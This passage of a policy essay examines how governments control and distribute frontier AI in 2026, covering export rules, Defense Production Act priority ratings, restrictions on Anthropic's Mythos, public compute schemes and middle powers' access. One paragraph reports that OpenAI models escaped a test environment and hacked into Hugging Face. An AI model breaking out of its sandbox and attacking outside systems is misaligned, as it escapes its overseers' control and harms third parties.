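The department could reply that a rival can imitate a model by collecting enough of its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. But the same rules exempt compiled code, which a rival can also take apart and study. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the department on similar grounds. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

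The government has firmer authority to claim capacity for itself. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts before its other work. Officials do this by attaching a priority rating to an order. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies regularly use ratings, including for software and computing services. For AI, a rating would give the government priority over other customers for the same product.

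*Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules sets out two ratings. A "DO" order takes priority over all unrated orders, and a "DX" order takes priority over both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a supplier must accept a rated order for something it normally sells, even if it has promised its capacity to someone else. If it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, it must divert goods that are ready for another customer, according to *Preferential scheduling* (2019). The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) confirms that a supplier must honor a rating even at the expense of earlier unrated orders.

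Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of work an hour and has sold 90 of them to ordinary customers. The government places a DO order for 25 units and later a DX order for 10 more.

| Stage | Ordinary customers | DO order | DX order | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After the DO order | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| After the DX order | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The first order uses the spare capacity and then displaces 15 units of ordinary work. The second displaces another 10. The DX order would take capacity from the DO order only if the provider had no ordinary work left to displace. The government gets its 35 units without any new chips, and ordinary customers lose 25.

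The Act also gives the government broader powers to make companies accept contracts and to allocate goods and services. During the Korean War, the government used them to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Officials have hardly used the allocation power since, and its limits are uncertain. By default, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. A rated order for more access to an existing model is therefore much easier to defend than an order to retrain the model without its safeguards.

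On February 24, 2026, two months before the dispute over Mythos, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless it dropped its restrictions on military use by that Friday. The threat concerned the terms of use, not a shortage of capacity. President Biden had earlier used a different part of the Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, under an order that Trump later revoked. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that experts said such powers had never been tested against frontier models. Trump maintained that they were sufficient. The Act was due to expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

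Some critics object to any wider use of the Act. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have steadily stretched the meaning of national defence, turning a law for wartime production into a way to subsidise favoured industries. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the Trump administration extended the Act's use to grid equipment, natural gas and coal in 2026. If the Act were also used for AI capacity, an agency could claim priority for routine office work as well as for an emergency, and ordinary customers would have few ways to object.

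### Testing the two arguments

Limited capacity is a weak reason to keep other customers out. If agencies feared that 70 more companies would slow their own use of Mythos, they could have reserved capacity by contract, as large commercial buyers do. In an emergency, they could have used a priority rating. Either would have protected the government's share and left Anthropic free to offer the rest to anyone it trusted.

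Supporters of a limit on customers can answer that priority is harder to use in practice. During a cyberattack, an agency may need the model within minutes, while officials may take days to agree on an order. That order might displace power companies defending themselves against the same attack. And the government could not easily sign a new contract with Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. These are good reasons to reserve capacity in advance, but they support a limit on new customers only for the weeks or months before a reservation takes effect or new chips arrive.

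Priority access also does not help an agency when its provider's data centre loses power. The American Security Project's concerns about continuity include disruption inside data centres. To keep using a model during an outage, the agency would need a second site or a second supplier.

The argument from danger is stronger the more a model adds to what attackers can already do. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable, withdrawing Fable gave little protection. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made this point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the danger was much greater. The government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter, and it may have had good reason not to explain a working attack in public. It could still have shown the evidence to independent experts with security clearances and published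 their conclusion.

The evidence for restricting Mythos in April was better. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous for general release, and the model's test results exceeded those of all earlier models. Even so, the case for a restriction weakens as other developers catch up. The August procedure does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it cannot restrict access to the advanced Chinese models that anyone may download. Once such models are available, how much a restriction achieves depends partly on enforcement.

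Limits on who may buy a model also don't address some dangers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Spencer Fane. Such limits would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was testing the models itself. The incident supports the underlying claim that strong hacking ability is a matter for governments, but the remedy would be rules for how companies test their models.

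### Secrecy, favouritism and slower defence

Some critics of the government's actions accept government control. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. Their main complaint is that nobody outside the government knows the rules. The Transformer article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the model's release and without an agreed threshold. A developer that does not know the threshold cannot design a model to stay below it, and a customer cannot judge whether the model it relies on will remain available.

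Defenders of secrecy usually argue that hackers would learn from a published test which abilities the government fears, and that developers could train their models to pass it. That is a fair reason to classify the test questions, but it does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can appeal.

The order did at least lay some groundwork. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. The center considered this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order had provided.

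Secrecy makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. The president could also approve one company's model and delay a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the government's feud with Anthropic gives critics some reason to worry. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against the company.

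Defenders can point out that OpenAI also had to delay its model, despite being on better terms with the administration, and that Anthropic regained both of its models within three weeks. Leaving the choice to companies would not make it neutral either. Anthropic picked the first 50 users of Mythos by its own methods, and companies have commercial favourites. But a customer turned away by one company can try a competitor, while a government can block access to every American supplier at once, which is a reason to hold officials to stricter rules than companies.

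Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) adds that any licensing of model parameters should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether the parameters count as speech. Such a law would take time to pass and might be out of date by then. But without one, the June restriction came in a Friday-evening letter that cited a rule about military intelligence and shut out ordinary customers around the world.

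Restrictions can also weaken the defence they are meant to help. OpenAI complained that the limited preview kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Suppose a model can find flaws both in a widely used operating system and in a program that one hospital wrote for itself. If the operating system's maker has early access, it can fix its flaws and send the update to everyone, so the hospital benefits without using the model. But nobody else is checking the hospital's own program, so it stays exposed until the hospital gets access or someone with access offers to help.

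A short head start for the makers of common software is therefore easier to justify than a long delay for everyone else. The 13 days between OpenAI's preview and its general release probably did most defenders little harm, since they could still use older models. A six-month delay would be harder to defend, especially if attackers could obtain a similar model elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could also slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Foreign hospitals and banks were worse off than American ones in June because the Commerce Department's letter excluded them by nationality, regardless of their need or security record.

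## The case for treating access as a public entitlement

Some writers argue that the public should decide how to distribute access to AI, much as it does with schooling, because they expect AI to affect how well people learn, what they earn and how much political influence they have. They think the decision should not start from whether people can pay, as it does in a market, or whether officials trust them, as it does under security controls.

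### Why the public might have a claim

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and uses it so heavily that it sometimes stops answering him for hours or even days. A $100 plan would give him five times as much usage, but he would have to give up other things to afford it. For him this is only an annoyance, but he worries about a future in which AI agents manage people's money or negotiate with the government over their benefits. If compute is still expensive by then, people with more money will get more done, and the gap between rich and poor will widen.

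In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues expect free access to AI to shrink as demand outgrows the supply of energy and network capacity. People who can afford the best services could then outperform others who spent years learning a skill. Crowcroft and colleagues also point out that companies trained their models on text, images and research that the public produced. Patents and copyrights expire, and libraries lend books to everyone, because society has a claim on knowledge. For the same reason, they think AI built from that knowledge should not be available only to those who can pay.

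The argument from training data supports giving the public something in return, but not necessarily free access. A novelist can learn the craft from library books and still charge for a novel, and taxing AI companies to fund hospitals would also repay the public. The argument from equal opportunity supports access more directly, because it concerns what people lose by going without AI.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, makes a similar argument about politics, saying that equal votes assume citizens bring roughly equal mental abilities to a decision, and that those abilities may soon depend on which model a person can run. Citizens' abilities have never been that equal, and there are other reasons for equal votes. But someone who can't understand a planning proposal, or write a good objection to it, does have less influence, which is one reason to have public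 schools. None of these three works measures how much a better model adds to a person's marks, pay or influence, so the strength of the claim is uncertain.

### Four ways to provide it

The simplest entitlement is a basic allowance for each person. Suppose a government paid for ten exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, or 3.65 million tokens a year. At $25 per million tokens, the early-2026 price of output from Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost about $91 per person. At $0.06 per million, the late-2024 price of a model about as good as the best of 2021, it would cost 22 cents. For a country of 50 million people, the annual bill would be $4.6 billion at the higher price and $11 million at the lower one. The cost therefore depends far more on the quality of the model than on the number of questions.

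Utility regulation would put the duty to provide access on the seller instead. Governments required private telephone and electricity monopolies to serve everyone at regulated rates, without favouring any customers. Litowitz and colleagues propose similar rules for AI chips, a market they see as a natural monopoly. They think competition can work among model developers if governments enforce antitrust law and require companies to disclose more about their products.

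A ban on discrimination would help a start-up that suspects its rivals are getting better terms. Price regulation would be harder because costs fall a thousandfold in three years, too fast for a regulator that reviews prices every few years. A duty to serve would not by itself create capacity, and it would need an exception for models too dangerous for general release. The company that makes nearly all the leading chips is in Taiwan, outside the jurisdiction of an American or European utility regulator.

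A commons would leave the rules to the users. In the 1960s the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics, found many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had avoided this for generations. She identified eight features that lasting arrangements tend to have:

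- Everyone knows who the members are and what they share.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in line with what they contribute.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- Monitors answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with the offence.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the group's right to organise itself.
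- Large systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

Suppose ten universities share 1,000 GPUs. Their researchers can see one another's usage and vote to change the shares before a conference deadline. A laboratory that exceeds its share gets a warning, then lower priority, and loses access only if it continues.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's features to AI and finds compute the hardest part to hold in common. Ostrom studied resources that are hard to fence off, where the problem was overuse. Data centre owners can easily exclude people, so the problem with compute is gaining access. Her rules could help a group that already has machines, but they don't explain how a group would get them.

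Garrido-Merchán also warns that sharing chips achieves little if a company then keeps the resulting model to itself. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, is a more promising example. An open group of researchers built it on a public supercomputer and published its parameters.

Public computing, the most common of the four in practice, uses government money to give particular groups access to machines. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, studied schemes in several countries for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Some governments run general scientific supercomputers, and some build machines specifically for AI. Others support networks of smaller data centres or hand out vouchers for commercial services. Most schemes serve researchers, so they do little for a school, a local council or someone like O'Malley.

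### How many questions can the world ask?

Litowitz and colleagues try to put a number on what there is to distribute. They start with a high projection of the electricity that AI will use in the United States in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours (TWh), and assume that each token takes 0.0005 watt-hours:

326 × 10¹² watt-hours ÷ 0.0005 watt-hours per token ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year

Divided among 8 billion people, that is about 225,000 tokens per person per day. If a short question and its answer use 100 tokens, everyone on Earth could ask about 2,200 questions a day. Litowitz and colleagues call this supply large enough to matter but finite enough to require choice, and they conclude that choosing between a medical diagnosis and a disposable video is a political matter. Markets, governments or AI companies could make these choices. At present, the companies make most of them through their prices,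 usage limits and terms of service.

The table changes their assumptions, using other figures from the same paper.

| Assumptions | Questions per person per day |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2,200 |
| Low electricity projection (165 TWh) | 1,130 |
| 35% of the electricity goes to training | about 1,450 |
| Energy per token at the top of the measured range | about 560 |
| Energy per token at the bottom of the measured range | about 11,000 |
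| 1,000 tokens per question | 225 |
| Low electricity, 35% for training and 1,000 tokens per question | about 70 |

The figure of 2,200 is an upper bound only in that it uses the high electricity projection. It leaves out data centres outside the United States and assumes no improvement in efficiency after 2024, so the true number could be higher. The length of a question is more likely to lower the number, since a legal memorandum can take 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and an agent that works on a program for hours uses far more.

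Applying the same method to 2024 reveals a bigger problem. American AI used about 65 TWh that year, enough by this formula to produce 44,500 tokens per person per day. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that people actually used about 125. They infer that the world was short of hardware rather than energy, but a lack of chips cannot explain the gap, because AI hardware did consume the 65 TWh. At 0.0005 watt-hours each, the tokens people used would have needed less than 0.3% of that electricity. Either most of it went to other things, such as training and older kinds of AI, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

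If the same gap persisted in 2028, the budget would be about six short questions a day instead of 2,200. The gap has probably narrowed. By mid-2025, Google's models alone were processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 4,000 a day for each person on Earth, although that total includes both text the models read and text they wrote. The calculation shows how many questions a given amount of electricity could answer if all of it were used for that, but it doesn't reliably predict how many questions people will be able to ask.

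The political conclusion depends even more on demand, which the paper does not forecast. If everyone asked ten short questions a day, they would use less than half a percent of the budget, and making videos would not take compute away from medical diagnosis. Crowcroft and colleagues, by contrast, imagine that the apps on one person's phone together send 60 requests a second at peak times. At that rate, one person's 2,200 questions would last 37 seconds. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, but the comparison shows that a finite supply requires hard choices only if demand exceeds it. The case for funding research into antibiotic resistance, another of the paper's examples, does not depend on a demand forecast, because it rests on the tendency of markets to neglect work that benefits everyone.

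Litowitz and colleagues also ask what people alive now owe to later generations. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for less than a tenth of the same benefit today, and they consider the choice of rate an ethical one that needs defending. Concern for later generations is a good reason to use AI for research with distant benefits. It is a weaker reason to use less AI, because a chip left idle in 2026 will be no use to anyone in 2076. Saving copper or fuel could help later generations, though.

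### What public schemes deliver

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the best-known American public compute scheme. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining government supercomputers with credits and other resources from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its capacity at roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 340 times as many.

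The scheme is open to researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and public agencies, and to small businesses with federal grants. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, applicants who submit by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of that month, so they wait between two and about six weeks. Awards last a year.

Demand for the National AI Research Resource exceeded supply from the start. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported in May 2024 that reviewers had approved 50 projects, but NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said there weren't enough resources for all of them.

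The pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). With one-year awards, about 360 would have held one at a time. If they had shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have had about 14. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands, but 14 would be useful to an academic. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at once, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

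The pilot has supported projects including a model that identifies crop pests and another that helps plan treatment for cervical cancer, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, with $35 million over five years for a website, training and coordination. Even if all that money went on chips, it would buy only about 1,000 H100s at their 2022 price. NSF also plans regional AI hubs, but its call for proposals requires members to pay for any new computing. FedScoop noted that Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025.

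The European Union spends more through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Academic and public-sector researchers can apply to use the machines for free, and so can companies that agree to publish their results. In late 2024 the programme added AI Factories, regional centres that offer computing and support to researchers, start-ups and industry. The EU planned to have 15 by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. Even so, the whole seven-year budget is about a quarter of what OpenAI's Abilene site will cost.

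India relies more on subsidy. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government provides vouchers for commercial computing, which researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find through an online marketplace. Nagar and Eaves considered the programme at an early stage in August 2025. Vouchers are quick to set up because the government does not have to build anything, but they buy less when a chip shortage raises prices. A $1,000 voucher pays for 333 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, but 278 at $3.60. A large voucher scheme could also help push prices up, because it would add buyers without adding chips.

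Winning an award of AI access does not guarantee that researchers can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer AI access to academics, including NAIRR and several run by AI companies. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved. Lavinda had won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team at an American university that required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting approval, she had received only an automatic ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but programmes that count only awards would not detect them.

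### Could an entitlement work in practice?

Public capacity is small, and it ages quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, each with roughly five times the inference throughput of the last, according to company figures cited by Litowitz and colleagues. At that rate, a chip installed in 2024 would do about one twenty-fifth of the work of a new one by 2028. If a government takes several years to plan and buy a supercomputer, the machine may already be out of date when it opens.

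Old chips still work, though, and a student testing an idea on a small model may not need new ones. A government can also buy chips in yearly batches instead of all at once. Vouchers avoid the problem of ageing hardware by letting people rent whatever is current, although Davies and Vipra warn that they may subsidise the dominant companies and leave a country just as dependent on them. Public schemes are small mostly because they lack money. Their size counts against the claim that existing programmes amount to an entitlement, but it does not show that a larger programme would fail.

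Someone also has to choose who gets the computing, and powerful applicants may come to control that choice. Lovén argues that public cooperatives move gatekeepers from the capital markets to the committees that write the rules, rather than removing them. Davies and Vipra recommend protecting public schemes from industry lobbying, a particular risk where companies donate the computing in the hope of gaining customers.

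There is some evidence that access goes to the well-off. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. That does not prove favouritism, because those universities also employ many of the people who need large computers. A fairer test would compare success rates among similar applications from different kinds of university.

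Long application forms favour institutions with staff to fill them in, and careful review takes a lot of staff time. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a plan for British public computing, reports that reviews could take 60 to 100 person-hours, and identifies manual review, not hardware, as the main administrative bottleneck. It recommends approving small requests quickly and checking use afterwards. An American programme, ACCESS, already approves small requests quickly and keeps competitive review for large ones. For middle-sized requests, a board could set a minimum standard and draw lots among the applications that meet it, which would leave less room for lobbying.

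A personal allowance needs no committee, but people may spend it on things that matter little, such as making joke videos. Supporters can reply that libraries lend thrillers as well as textbooks, and that officials are poor judges of what is useful to someone else. If people could sell unused tokens, the tokens would go to buyers who value them more. But then the allowance would be little different from cash, and a family behind on its heating bill might prefer the cash. The best reason to give tokens instead is that other people benefit when someone learns or takes part in politics, but this applies to some uses much more than others. It supports an allowance through schools, libraries and advice centres more strongly than a flat amount for everyone.

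The objection that cheap models already meet basic needs is harder to answer. Many people can use a chatbot for free, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. A pupil who wants help with fractions probably doesn't need a frontier model. Open-weight models also help, although a free licence is of little use to someone without the chips to run the model. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that no AI system has yet qualified under the main international standard for digital public goods, which covers open software and data that serve development.

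Cheap models are less adequate when people compete. A tenant with a basic model may lose to a landlord with a much better one, even if the tenant's model would have seemed remarkable two years earlier. An entitlement meant to prevent that would have to improve every time the best models did. It would cost closer to $91 per person than 22 cents, and the landlord could still buy more. In such disputes, it may be cheaper to simplify the procedure or pay for a human adviser than to keep upgrading everyone's AI. More free tokens also would not remove the main obstacle for people who lack a good internet connection or whose language the models handle badly.

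## Access to AI between states

A government can distribute only the AI that its country can obtain. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so their hospitals, banks and armies rely on foreign suppliers, who must obey their own governments. The problem is most pressing for middle powers, states such as Canada and Japan that have sizeable economies but no frontier developer.

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that middle powers should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Canada, the European Union, Japan and other governments asked for access to it so they could prevent attacks, as Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported for Bloomberg.

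Losing access to foreign AI would do harm immediately, because users cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not yet asked. A hospital that used a foreign model to read scans would have to find another model that day or go back to having staff read them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly American policy can change. In 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. In June 2026 it issued an order that made no exception for allies and led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

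### Leicht's argument

In May 2026, a month before that order, Anton Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective. Leicht, who writes about AI policy and middle powers, based this prediction on three trends.

Leicht starts with security. A developer whose model could help hackers gives it first to defenders, then to trusted customers, and to everyone else perhaps only after newer models have overtaken it. Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the answers of a better one. Leicht thinks distillation partly explains the success of companies such as DeepSeek, which he put six to nine months behind the leaders. A developer with only six months to earn back its research costs has a strong reason to check who its customers are and where they live.

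An extra copy of a program cost Microsoft almost nothing to produce, so it wanted every customer it could get. A large foreign market is less attractive to an AI company that is short of chips, so that country's government has less to bargain with. Leicht does not expect falling prices to solve this, because although last year's capabilities get cheaper, a bank whose attackers have the newest model needs it too.

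Finally, officials who help decide who gets a model can use that power for other purposes. Leicht points to the Trump administration's habit of bargaining over several subjects at once, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence in order to break a deadlock over trade.

These pressures reinforce one another. Fear of misuse gives officials a reason to review foreign customers. AI companies have little reason to object during a shortage, because they can sell the same capacity at home. Those that need the government's goodwill also have a reason to avoid customers whom officials dislike. Leicht expected new models to go first to American security agencies, then to American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to other firms that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would use limited versions through apps until the next generation of models arrived.

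A shortage does not by itself favour Americans, though. If a Japanese bank offers more than an American one for the same capacity, the company selling it earns more by serving the Japanese bank. The argument therefore holds only if there is political pressure to favour Americans or foreign buyers can't afford to compete. Leicht expects both. He doubts that European businesses can earn enough from AI to outbid American ones, or that most governments are ready to pay millions of dollars for a subscription.

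### What happened after May

By December 2026, two of the strongest models were much easier to buy than Leicht had predicted. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 available to all users on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra to developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

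Those prices are 60% higher than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, which fits Leicht's view that the best models keep getting more expensive. But Fable 5.2 was cheaper than the version before it. OpenAI also reported that Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

The main restriction was on what customers could do with the model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need Mythos for work in those fields must apply and pass Anthropic's checks. A law firm in Paris could therefore use Fable 5.2 as soon as one in New York could, but a foreign agency that wanted to search for software flaws might have to wait for access to Mythos.

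The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had promised it the model in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US order then cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version. Selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The EU did not confirm ENISA's access until September 10, 11 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use.

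The length of the EU's delay depends on the starting point. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counted from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted the months of negotiation. The table also includes the public's wait for Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first Mythos-class model for general use.

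| Who waited | For what | How long |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable 5, after the first release of Mythos | Less than three months |
| The public | GPT-5.6, after its first partners | 13 days |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, after its first partners | Three months |
| ENISA | Any version of Mythos, from the start of negotiations | Five months |

Some allies had better access than others. Britain was among the few countries that could test Mythos early on, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

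These events support Leicht on security and on the role of the American government. They give less support to the argument about cost, because the reports attribute ENISA's wait to negotiations and the June order, not to a lack of chips. The events also don't show Washington trading access to a model for a concession on trade or defence. Competition helped the EU too, since ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it received Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A second supplier is useful when one company is slow or unwilling, but a single American order could cover both companies.

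### What a given number of chips buys

Many governments have responded by trying to get more chips. In 2025 Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, complained that few of them had decided what the chips were for. He described four thresholds that a country could aim for:

- **Specialised inference:** running a few systems at home because they are secret, vital or need very fast responses, such as software that controls a power grid.
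- **All domestic inference:** running every model that the country's people and businesses use.
- **Specialised training:** building models for particular purposes, often with military or industrial data that the country does not want to send abroad.
- **Frontier training:** building models as good as the best in the world.

Leicht wrote that most national projects aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. He did not give a chip count for each threshold, but the figures for AI companies allow a rough comparison.

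A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about 3,000 copies of a large model if each copy needs 32 chips. That is more than enough for a power grid, a tax office and an intelligence agency, so the country could buy fewer chips for these uses. Good security would matter more than the number of chips, because a system too sensitive to run abroad is also a target for spies.

Running everything at home is harder to plan for. OpenAI used about 850,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of its total, to serve users at the end of 2025. If one country accounted for 5% of that use, its share would have been about 42,500, which the 100,000 chips would have covered. But if people began using AI ten times as heavily, the country would need 425,000 for the same share, unless the models became more efficient. Leicht calls this threshold a moving target. A country that reached it would be safer from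 a sudden cut-off but not independent, because it would still have to import new chips and models.

Specialised training may need fewer chips, depending on the model. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to build models for robots, factories and other physical systems. Brookings considers the project promising because Japanese manufacturers have data that others lack, but notes that the chips remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

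Almost none of these projects could train a frontier model. Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be less than half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and the company was still adding more. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* cited about a million Amazon Trainium2 chips that were coming online for Anthropic at a 2.2-gigawatt campus. A country would also need some of the world's best researchers.

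Leicht estimated that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to a summary of an interview by Tom Reed. Leicht considers the project a last resort and thinks it probably won't happen.

### Building at home

The EU's "gigafactories" are among the largest public attempts to build domestic computing capacity. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of these AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU budget, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. An earlier plan was for up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Seven sites of that size would add about 700,000 chips in Europe. The programme funds computing capacity but does not guarantee access to any American model.

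Delay is a bigger problem than a lack of ambition. The Commission announced the programme in February 2025, but construction had not begun by June 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper estimates that a project takes 22 months to get from approval to its first working chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A typical German project approved in December 2026 would therefore open in the middle of 2030.

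### Trading data centres for access

Leicht prefers a bargain he calls "compute for access". A country offers American companies a good place to build data centres, perhaps with cheap electricity. In return, the companies sign a contract that guarantees the country access to their best models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, he said this access should at least equal that of the American commercial market.

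The data centre gives the host country leverage. If the company breaks its promise, the host can end the electricity deal and leave the company with an expensive building it can't use. If the American government orders a cut-off, the company has a reason to lobby against it because its money is at stake. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a modern 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the threat could be serious.

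The contract would have to be drafted carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data centres, so cutting the power might punish a cloud company that had no say in who could use the model. A promise to treat foreigners and Americans equally would also have gaps. Anthropic would not have broken it by switching off Fable for everyone on June 12. When selected American organisations regained Mythos two weeks later, a lawyer could have argued that they were not part of the ordinary commercial market and so fell outside the promise. And no contract would entitle Anthropic to disobey an export order.

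Governments may also do better to offer data centre owners a faster start than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Approving the site and connecting it to the grid a year sooner would therefore be worth more to the owner than halving the power bill, and would require less public money. The government would also need to protect the building, as Leicht warns that developers will not want to put a model's parameters where spies could steal them.

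The UAE is the largest test so far. In May 2025 the American government announced a deal under which G42, an Emirati company, would buy and run a large number of Nvidia chips. Leicht thought the country might have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if everything went to plan. Buying chips does not by itself give the UAE a right to use the best American models. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Norway and the UAE had received anything in return for their data centres, Leicht said they had been able to ask for different things and that the UAE's deals had been an uphill battle.

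Hosting has some benefits even without a guarantee. A government can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to work with local companies. But the government does not control the models that run there, and a model that stops receiving updates soon falls behind. A data centre can also become a military target. In March 2026, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

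### Joining an alliance

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a "compute coalition". It would be a loose network, without a formal organisation or agreement on every part of AI policy. Members would approve one another's investments faster, invest together in scarce materials, share safety research and agree on how to report accidents. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, for example, and South Korea memory chips. The proposal would make members more useful to one another, but it would not commit any American company to supplying a particular model.

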